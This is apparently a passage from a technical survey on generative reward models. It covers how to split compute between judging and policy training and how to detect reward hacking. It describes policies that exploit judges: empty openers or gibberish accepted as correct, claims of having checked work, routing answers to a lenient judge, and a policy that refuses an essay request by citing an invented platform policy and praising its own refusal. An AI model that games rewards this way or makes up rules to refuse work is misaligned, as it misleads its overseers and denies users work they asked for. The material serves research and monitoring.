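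The meta reward model in the table rates how likely each judgement is to be correct. The system then adds up the answer scores from only the higher-rated half of the judgements. The meta reward model is a scalar model, so the system is a hybrid that uses a generative model to judge the answers and a scalar model to rate those judgements.

Liu and colleagues trained it on judgements from DeepSeek-GRM and an older DeepSeek model. A judgement counted as correct if its scores agreed with the preference label, even if its critique was faulty.

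The number of judgements the meta reward model keeps makes a difference. These are the results with 32 samples:

| Judgements kept | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 | 60.4 | 69.7 | 71.0 |
| 16 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |
| 8 | 64.7 | 69.1 | 72.7 |
| 1 | 65.2 | 65.2 | 71.5 |

Keeping fewer judgements raised accuracy on checkable tasks, but keeping only one lowered it sharply on RMB. Liu and colleagues' scalar generalist was also strong on PPE Correctness and weak on RMB. Relying more on the scalar component therefore seems to bring in both its strengths and its weaknesses.

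Selection helped most with exact instructions, where accuracy rose from 61.0% to 70.4% when the system kept 16 judgements. Accuracy on code reached only 50.8%. The meta reward model can choose a good judgement only if the GRM writes one.

### More samples, more training or a larger model

Liu and colleagues also compared repeated sampling with using a larger judge. On RewardBench, the 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-GRM scored 88.4% with one judgement. The 27-billion-parameter version scored 88.5% with 32 judgements, and 89.8% with eight judgements and the meta reward model.

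A small judge can therefore match a much larger one on this benchmark. But the comparison does not show that sampling is a better use of computation than a larger model, because the two judges were trained differently. The larger one learned from only 50,000 selected judgements and had no RL, while the smaller one learned from 186,000 and then went through RL. Before RL, the smaller judge scored 84.5% with one judgement and 85.3% with eight, well below the larger model.

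The 32 judgements also took more computation than one judgement of the same length by the larger model would. The computation for each token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters in use, and 32 × 27 billion is 864 billion. The larger model has 671 billion parameters and uses only some of them for each token, because it has a mixture-of-experts design.

The RL phase gives a more direct comparison between training and sampling. It took 15.6 hours on 128 GPUs, or about 2,000 GPU-hours, and raised the smaller model's average with one judgement from 68.8 to 69.9. That 1.1-point gain equals the gain from taking 32 samples instead of one. Training also made sampling more useful, since going from one sampled judgement to eight added 1.5 points before RL and 2.7 after.

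### Reasoning at length only when needed

Many pairs are easy enough to judge without a long analysis. In *Reason Only When Needed*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a judge called E-GRM that reasons at length only when it is uncertain. It generates five short answers in parallel and, if at least four agree, returns that answer. Otherwise it writes several long chains of reasoning, and a small scalar model picks the best one.

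The largest version, with 32 billion parameters, scored 91.5% on RewardBench, 79.2% on RM-Bench and 74.3% on RMB. The RM-R1 version of the same size built on a chat model scored about the same.

Xue and colleagues measured the savings on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, with a 14-billion-parameter model:

| Version | Accuracy (%) | Computation (trillion operations) | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
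| Full method | 78.4 | 15.7 | 2.2 |
| Always reasons at length | 75.2 | 23.4 | 3.4 |
| Majority vote instead of the scalar scorer | 72.8 | 15.9 | 2.2 |

The model answered 58% of the problems without long reasoning, which saved about a third of the computation and time compared with always reasoning at length. The paper's text gives savings of 49% and 62%, but these don't match its table. The 49% appears to be how much computation increases when the model always reasons at length, which corresponds to a saving of 33%. The scalar scorer had the larger effect on accuracy, adding 5.6 points over a majority vote.

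The savings may be different for judging, where guesses often agree by chance. In a pairwise comparison, at least four of five random guesses will match 37.5% of the time, so agreement is weaker evidence that the verdict is correct. All five runs can also make the same mistake.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, tested a similar idea directly on judging. Their 8-billion-parameter model gives a verdict with its first token. It goes on to reason only if the probabilities of the two verdicts are close and it also gives noticeable probability to irrelevant tokens. These are its averages over RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench:

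| Mode | Accuracy (%) | Time per pair (s) |
|---|---|---|
| First token only | 77.6 | 0.12 |
| Reasoning when uncertain | 84.3 | 19.1 |
| Reasoning every time | 84.2 | 26.1 |

Selective reasoning cut the time by 27% without losing accuracy. The saving was 44% on RewardBench but only 9.5% on JudgeBench, where more pairs needed reasoning. A developer whose prompts are mostly difficult would therefore probably save little time.

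The scalar model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B was a strong competitor, averaging 83.2% on the same benchmarks without writing any reasoning. Wu and colleagues say it was trained on 20 million annotations, while their own reasoning model used 20,000 examples. The reasoning model scored higher on RM-Bench (87.9% to 82.6%) but slightly lower on the other two benchmarks. Large amounts of preference data can evidently replace much of the reasoning, though not on every kind of test.

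### Distilling a slow judge into a fast one

A developer can also use a slow judge to train a fast one, then run only the fast one during policy training. *Z-Reward* (Jin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) does this for generated images. Its 27-billion-parameter teacher reasons about an image and then assigns a probability to each possible score. If it gives probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 to scores of 3, 4 and 5, the reward is the average score weighted by probability, 3.8. A 9-billion-parameter student learns to predict the same probabilities without writing out the reasoning.

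The teacher agreed with human preferences on 89.6% of pairs, and the student, which output one token, agreed on 88.6%. A student of the same size trained only on human scores reached 74.6%. Jin and colleagues also tried teaching a student to reason like the teacher through on-policy distillation, which Su and colleagues used for text judges. That student wrote about 750 tokens per judgement and reached 83.1%, so copying the teacher's conclusions worked better here.

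The result may not carry over to mathematics or code, where a judge often needs intermediate steps to find an error. *RM-Distiller* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence from text. It distils Qwen3-14B, a generative judge, into a scalar model with 3 billion parameters. The teacher corrects a poor answer with as few changes as possible and scores both versions. The student learns to reproduce the gap between the scores and keeps training on text prediction to preserve its language skills.

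| Judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench, easy pairs | RM-Bench, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 83.9 | 83.6 | 52.1 |
| Student trained on the teacher's verdicts alone | 71.8 | 89.8 | 19.8 |
| Student trained with the full method | 80.2 | 87.2 | 34.6 |

The full method recovered most of the teacher's accuracy on RewardBench. But the student did much worse than guessing on the hard pairs, probably because it relied on surface features that pointed to the wrong answer. A developer should therefore test a distilled judge separately on hard pairs.

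Zhou and colleagues also trained policies using students distilled from GPT-4o as the reward. With GRPO and one of their two prompt sets, the policy trained with the full method's student had a length-adjusted score of 20.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 17.9% for the policy trained with the simpler student. They did not train a policy with the teacher as the reward, so it is unclear how much performance was lost through distillation.

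### What it costs to judge eight answers

Suppose the policy writes eight 500-token answers to a 200-token prompt. A written judgement of one answer or one pair takes 750 tokens, close to Mix-GRM's average of 731. A judgement that scores all eight answers together takes 2,000. The judge writes 50 tokens per second, and reading time is negligible.

| Method | Judgements | Tokens read | Tokens written | Time if all run at once | Time if eight run at once |
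|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar score for each answer | 8 | 5,600 | 0 | Under 1 s | Under 1 s |
| One written judgement for each answer | 8 | 5,600 | 6,000 | 15 s | 15 s |
| Every pair, in both orders | 56 | 67,200 | 42,000 | 15 s | 105 s |
| Each answer judged eight times | 64 | 44,800 | 48,000 | 15 s | 120 s |
| All answers judged together, eight times | 8 | 33,600 | 16,000 | 40 s | 40 s |

The policy wrote only 4,000 tokens to produce the answers, so judging every pair requires more than ten times as much writing. Reusing the calculations for repeated text can reduce the computation needed for reading. If the judge reads each answer once and then writes eight judgements of it, it reads 5,600 tokens instead of 44,800.

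Judging all the answers together takes the least computation of the three repeated or pairwise methods. Liu and colleagues found that it hardly affected DeepSeek-GRM's accuracy on RMB. The judge scored 62.3% for helpfulness and 57.0% for harmlessness, compared with 62.1% and 57.5% when it read the answers in pairs. But judging the answers together is the slowest method when there are enough machines to run everything at once, because the judge has to write its tokens one after another.

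Delay matters in policy training because the optimiser needs the rewards before it can update the policy. For example, a step with 64 prompts, eight answers per prompt and eight judge scores per answer requires 4,096 judgements. If the judge's servers can run 512 at once and each batch takes 15 seconds, the rewards take 120 seconds per step, or about 33 hours over 1,000 steps. With eight times as many servers, the judge does the same amount of work, but the delay falls to 15 seconds per step, or about four hours in total.

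Adding servers after that doesn't help, because every judgement is already running. Only shorter judgements or a faster model can reduce the delay further. Judgements as long as RM-OPD's, which average 4,395 tokens, would take 88 seconds even with unlimited servers.

In practice, judgements vary in length, and the slowest can hold up the whole batch. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a setup with at most eight judge requests at a time, a 50-second time limit and three retries. An outside provider's limits can be tighter. Xu and colleagues had 200 requests per minute available in their routing experiments, and at that rate 4,096 judgements would take more than 20 minutes per step.

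### Sharing a budget with the policy

Computation used for judging is unavailable for training the policy. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, divide a fixed budget among generating answers, updating the policy and scoring answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter policy on mathematics with several kinds of reward. With rule-based rewards, training reward was highest when about 72% of the budget went to updates. With a 7-billion-parameter model scoring the reasoning steps, the best share for updates was about 44%, partly because scoring used some of the budget.

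The reward that required more computation brought little benefit on the final test. The best policy trained with it solved 71.4% of 500 problems, while the best policy trained with a simple check of the final answer solved 70.8%, a difference of three problems. A developer with a reliable verifier may therefore do better to use the computation to train the policy. The experiment covers only mathematics and small models, so it doesn't show how much computation to use for judging open-ended answers.

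The number of answers per prompt also affects the split. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) studies how to divide a sampling budget among prompts, answers per prompt and training steps, but uses a 0/1 reward. A GRM must also judge every extra answer. Going from 8 to 16 answers doubles the number of pointwise judgements, but raises the number of ordered pairs from 56 to 240. Liu and colleagues leave scaling a policy and its judge together to future work.

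### Choosing a split

For a long training run, improving the judge beforehand is usually a better use of computation than taking more judgements of each answer during the run. A run of 1,000 steps with 512 answers per step needs scores for 512,000 answers. Taking 32 judgements of each answer instead of one would add almost 12 billion tokens. If a GPU generates 1,000 tokens per second by processing many judgements at once, the extra judgements would take about 3,300 GPU-hours.

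DeepSeek-GRM gained the same 1.1 points from about 2,000 GPU-hours of RL. Under these assumptions, training the judge takes less compute overall after about 310,000 answers, and the developer can reuse the improved judge in later runs. The estimate leaves out the cost of collecting the judge's training data.

A sensible starting point is to have a well-trained or distilled judge give one short judgement per answer. The developer can then take extra samples for groups where the scores tie or the judge is uncertain. To test whether those samples help more than extra policy updates would, the developer can compare short policy runs with the same total budget.

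For a one-off selection among eight answers, repeated judging makes more sense than retraining the judge. The extra 31 judgements per answer would take about three minutes of GPU time, far less than retraining. Malik and colleagues found that benchmark gains predict performance better in this kind of selection than in policy training.

If a user is waiting for the answer, the judgements should be short and run in parallel. A scalar model can also reduce the eight answers to three before a GRM compares each pair of those three in both orders. This takes six written judgements instead of 56, but the scalar model has to be reliable enough in that domain not to discard the best answer.

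## Checking whether the combined reward is being exploited

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied it by training policies against one reward model and scoring them with a separate "gold" reward model, used in place of human judgement. The gold score rose at first, then fell as training against the first model continued.

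*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that using several reward models can reduce overoptimization. But a combination also has weak points that a single reward model doesn't.

### How a policy exploits two reward models

A policy can increase the combined reward by raising whichever model's score is easier to raise. Suppose the reward for a mathematics answer is the sum of a verifier's score and a GRM's score, and the GRM gives higher scores to answers that include a statement that they were carefully checked. The policy can add that statement to every answer, which is easier than solving more problems.

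When a router picks the judge, the policy can influence which judge scores its answers. Suppose the router sends familiar-looking answers to a strict safety specialist and unfamiliar ones to a more lenient generalist. If the policy phrases risky answers in an unusual way, more of them will go to the generalist.

The policy can also exploit an error that both reward models make. On the paracetamol question, both might give credit for any mention of a daily maximum without checking the figure. The policy would then learn to state a maximum confidently, whether or not it is right.

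The combined reward rises in all three cases, so the developer needs other measurements to tell them apart:

| Measurement | Weaker model exploited | Easier judge exploited | Shared mistake exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model's score | One rises, the other stalls or falls | Rises mainly on answers sent to one judge | Both rise |
| Share of answers sent to each judge | Not applicable | Shifts towards the easier judge | Little change |
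| Disagreement between the models | Rises | Rises, if both score a sample of the answers | Stays low or falls |
| Score from an outside judge | Stalls or falls | Stalls or falls | Stalls or falls, unless that judge makes the same mistake |

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tests a reward with a deliberately weak component. One judge scored answers against a rubric, and another added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer showed a chosen habit, such as praising itself or using certain words. In six of eight settings, the policy learned the habit, and the total reward then kept rising while the rubric score levelled off or fell.

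On instruction-following data, the policy began exploiting the bonus for certain words at step 116, but didn't exploit the bonus for self-praise until step 478. Early in training, the favoured words were slightly more common in good answers than in bad ones, so rewarding good answers also reinforced those words. Self-praise was more common in bad answers. A bias towards something that often accompanies good answers is therefore likely to be exploited sooner.

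The policy trained with the self-praise bonus scored 23.7 on a test of instruction following, compared with 33.3 for a policy trained without any bonus. On Arena-Hard, which uses a language model as the judge, the policy trained with the bonus scored slightly higher, at 10.5 to 8.5.

Mistakes that both models make are the hardest to detect because the models agree. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tend to make the same errors, especially when they come from the same developer or share an architecture, and that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. Rao and Callison-Burch found that Jev's errors overlapped with those of language-model judges, and that the overlap persisted with more capable language models and with a decision model from a second company. A judge from another family should therefore reduce the overlap but won't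 remove it.

### Verifiers that accept empty answers

A language model acting as a verifier can be easy to fool, even though a verifier may seem like the safer half of a combination. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when a training run collapsed. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and its KL divergence from the starting model surged. The policy was writing only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge accepted them even though it had the reference answer for comparison.

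The researchers then tried ten empty answers, including a blank space and a colon, on five sets of questions. The table shows how often each judge accepted them as correct.

| Judge | Average (%) | Worst case (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| The 7B model, fine-tuned on 160,000 graded answers | 1.1 | 11.5 |
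| The 7B model, with 20,000 opening sentences added as wrong answers | 0.1 | 2.9 |

Ordinary fine-tuning removed most of the 7B model's weakness, and the added sentences removed nearly all the rest. The final model agreed with human graders about as well as the version without them.

Longer reasoning was not a reliable fix. When the 7B model reasoned step by step and took a majority vote over five attempts, it accepted 87.6% of the empty answers to grade-school mathematics questions, up from 12.8%. Showing the model only the answer and the reference, without the question, worked better and cut the 72B model's rate on the same questions from 87.6% to zero. But on a set of general reasoning questions the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and many answers to such questions can't be judged without the question.

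*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025, first circulated as *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*) tested a combination of two verifiers. Rule-based programs almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they rejected 14% of the correct ones, so the researchers had a small language model recheck every answer that the rules rejected. An answer then passes if either verifier accepts it, so the policy can exploit the combined reward by finding wrong answers that the language model alone accepts. Requiring both verifiers to accept an answer would make the reward harder to exploit, but it would keep the rules' false rejections.

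With a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had not been fine-tuned as the second verifier, the policy averaged 57.3% on six mathematics tests, compared with 55.0% with rules alone. Fine-tuning the verifier made it more accurate on a fixed set of answers, but the policy trained with it averaged only 55.6%. That policy's training reward jumped around step 450. GPT-4o also graded the policy's answers to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint, and those scores did not rise at that point and later fell steeply. The policy had learned to earn reward by submitting a single bracket or long stretches of gibberish.

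The untrained verifier was also vulnerable, accepting 23.6% of answers made of empty symbols in a separate test, though the policy may not have found this weakness during training. A third verifier, xVerify-3B-Ia, gives a verdict without writing any reasoning. It accepted about 1% or less of the main kinds of fake answer, and its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training.

Using rules alone avoids these exploits but doesn't suit every task. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that a strong model-based verifier becomes very important when answers are hard to check by rule.

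### Generative rewards on open-ended tasks

RL with verifiable rewards often teaches a pretrained model to work step by step, check itself and go back when an approach fails. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, October 2025) reported that the model rarely learned these behaviors when trained only on open-ended prompts with a GRM as the reward. The policy answered with little or no real reasoning, and reward hacking was severe. The researchers suggest that the GRM's scores were easier to exploit than a verifier's, and that pretraining text contains less reasoning about such topics.

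They then trained on both kinds of task, using a verifier for about 304,000 mathematics and science problems and the GRM for 36,000 open-ended prompts. The policy now reasoned on open-ended prompts too. The table compares this run with one trained on the verifiable problems alone, both after 450 steps from the same 8-billion-parameter model.

| Test | Verifiable tasks only | Both kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
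| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 86.8 | 87.8 |
| Advanced science (GPQA-Diamond) | 48.9 | 48.0 |
| Chat (Arena-Hard) | 71.5 | 84.8 |

Adding the open-ended prompts greatly raised the chat score on Arena-Hard and hardly affected the mathematics or science scores. Because a language model grades the Arena-Hard responses, part of the gain could come from a style that such models rate highly.

Mixed training did not stop the hacking by itself. On open-ended prompts, the answers still grew quickly while the reasoning stayed about the same length. Zeng and colleagues added a penalty that starts when an answer is 512 tokens longer than its reasoning and reaches its maximum at 2,048 tokens. They also penalized long answers directly. The answers and reasoning then grew together, which suggests that developers should log their lengths separately.

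### When the reference judge is fooled too

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (March 2026) tested whether judges that reason are harder to exploit. Their reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores, using about 164,000 examples. Some of these judges gave a score directly. Others learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning and were then trained with GRPO to match its scores.

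The researchers trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against these small judges for up to 1,200 steps. The reference judge then scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

| Judge used in training | Score from that judge | Score from the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, 1.7 to 14 billion parameters | Reached or neared the maximum | Rose, then fell sharply |
| No reasoning, with rubrics from the reference judge | High | Fell in the same way |
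| Reasoning learned by RL alone, 4 and 8 billion | High | Fell in the same way |
| Reasoning imitated from the reference judge, 1.7 billion | Very high | Rose higher, then fell less severely |
| Reasoning imitated from the reference judge, 4 and 8 billion | Near the maximum | Kept rising, faster after 700 to 1,000 steps |

Neither larger judges without reasoning nor a KL penalty prevented the fall, though the larger judges delayed it. Agreement with the reference judge poorly predicted which judges would prevent the fall. The 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8 for agreement, where 100 is perfect, while the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9.

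The researchers read the answers of a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found that the model had learned to deceive judges, even though by these scores the larger reasoning judges had solved the problem. Asked for a 350-word essay on habits for success, the model refused, claiming platform policy forbade writing essays. It then added an end-of-response marker, a note praising the refusal, and an invented policy that banned exactly this request. It used the same strategy consistently in the more than 100 answers the researchers inspected.

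This policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, above DeepSeek-R1 at 89.2% and Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. It achieved this score by producing text that deceives judges rather than by writing better. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. A second Llama policy, trained with a pairwise reasoning judge, reached 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts in a similar way. It invented extra requirements that its own answer met, and the benchmark's judge, GPT-4.1, tended to treat them as if they came from the user.

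Liu and colleagues had already put rules against such tricks in the reference judge's prompt, and adding more specific ones did not help. The small reasoning judges had learned from the reference judge, so they probably shared its weaknesses. GPT-4.1, like the reference judge, comes from OpenAI. The study therefore shows that a stronger judge is not a sufficient check, but it leaves open whether a judge from an unrelated model family would have been fooled.

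The judges that failed without reasoning had to assess open-ended answers with no reference. xVerify doesn't write out reasoning either, but it compares a final answer with a known correct one, so its success is consistent with their failure.

### Rubrics that reward the wrong thing

An outside judge can also miss a problem because it uses the same rubric as the training judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and science questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (gpt-oss-120b). They checked the results with a panel of three frontier models from different developers.

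At each checkpoint, the researchers took the rubric criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and measured what share the whole panel rejected. With the weak judge on medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made similar proportions of each kind of mistake, such as giving full credit when an answer met only half of a requirement.

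The strong judge did not fully solve the problem. On medical questions, the panel preferred the trained policy's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it did not. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should include, and little went to errors it should avoid.

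*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes rubrics harder to exploit by leaving out a random part of each one at every training step. All answers to the same prompt are graded on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. An outside judge gave an 8-billion-parameter policy trained with about half the criteria left out an average of 57.4% on science questions late in training, compared with 50.4% under the full rubric. The score with dropout still fell 16.4 points from its peak, so the method only reduced the problem.

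### Searching for a reward model's own mistakes

A developer can also look for exploitable mistakes before the policy finds them. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) presents REFORM, a method for scalar reward models that uses the model's own scores to guide the search.

To find good answers that get low scores, REFORM uses a policy trained to write good answers. At each step, the policy proposes its most likely next tokens, and the search favours those that lower the reward while keeping the text fluent. To find bad answers that get high scores, REFORM uses a policy trained on reversed preferences and favours tokens that raise the reward.

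REFORM keeps a new answer only if the reward model ranks it wrongly against an answer from the original training pair. A new good answer, for example, must score below the original bad one. REFORM then adds the correctly labeled pair to the training data and retrains the reward model. Pathmanathan and Huang searched for variants of 5% of the training pairs, which added about 4,300 pairs to a set of 42,537.

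On average, padding, repetition, misspelled harmful words and harmful words in capitals reduced the models' accuracy less after retraining than before, though the models became slightly more sensitive to capitals. Accuracy on unchanged pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on another. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so these drops could be due to chance.

The method does not find every mistake or explain why a mistake occurs. It also scores several unfinished answers for every token it writes, which would be very slow with a GRM. A practical version for a combined reward would search for answers that the scalar specialist scores wrongly, then check which of those the GRM also scores wrongly. The mistakes that both models make are the most urgent to fix. People should check a sample of the labels, since the search assumes that its starting policies really write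 good or bad answers.

### A monitoring procedure

These checks can run alongside policy training:

1. Choose a held-out judge from a different family than either reward model or any model that taught them, and never use it as a reward. Every 20 to 25 steps, have it score answers to a fixed set of prompts from each domain, both with and without the rubric.
2. Log each reward model's score separately by domain, before any weighting or normalisation. Also log the share of answers sent to each judge, the lengths of the reasoning and the answer, and the KL divergence.
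3. Have both reward models score a random sample of answers, including those that a router would send to only one of them. Record how often they disagree about which of two answers is better.
4. Have people read a sample from each domain, mostly answers with high rewards.
5. Stop if the held-out score stays below its peak for three checks in a row while the training reward rises, and return to the checkpoint with the highest held-out score. Pause and read the answers if any score jumps suddenly.

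The held-out judge has the most evidence behind it. Every 20 steps, Yang and colleagues scored the policy with a held-out judge that cost 20 times as much per token as the training judge. On medical questions, the held-out judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The change in direction matters more than the size of the gap, because a judge that is too strict by a similar amount every time would create a gap but couldn't make its scores fall while the other judge's rise. The method can still fail if the policy learns to produce answers that both judges overrate, as Liu and colleagues found.

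Logging each component's scores separately worked in Wang and colleagues' experiments, but they had built one component to contain a single known bias. In ordinary training, both components may mix good judgement with several biases. Wang and colleagues also built an agent that looks for hacking in the prompts, answers and scores from training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, reports that an auditing agent with no access to the judge flagged all six hacked runs. The evidence for tracking routing shares is weaker because the routing experiments did not test whether a shift in those shares would reveal hacking.

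Disagreement with an outside judge is a well-supported warning sign, since it rose during hacking in experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues. There is less direct evidence that disagreement between the two combined models is a warning sign. A rise in disagreement is a good reason to investigate, but a low rate is weak reassurance because the models may share mistakes.

People found the deceptive refusals, which several judges had scored highly, by reading the answers. None of these studies tested how many answers people should read in each domain. If 5% of a domain's answers use a trick, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If the trick earns high rewards, people should find it sooner by reading high-reward answers.

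The evidence supports stopping near the held-out judge's peak, but the threshold of three checks is only a starting point. In Yang and colleagues' medical run, this threshold would have stopped training around step 300 instead of 600 if the scores had declined smoothly. A developer should use more prompts or wait for more checks if the held-out score varies a lot between neighbouring checkpoints.

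Mahmoud and colleagues also found a stopping signal that needs no outside judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns what the rubric asks for. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The signal can help decide when to consult the held-out judge, but it can't reveal a bad rubric.

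Developers can also set a limit on the reward in advance. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a 2023 method that trains several policies without a KL penalty and finds the reward at which their gold scores stop improving. The method then uses the most conservative of these values as the target for the real run. This requires extra training runs, which the developer would need to repeat after changing either reward model or the way their scores are combined.
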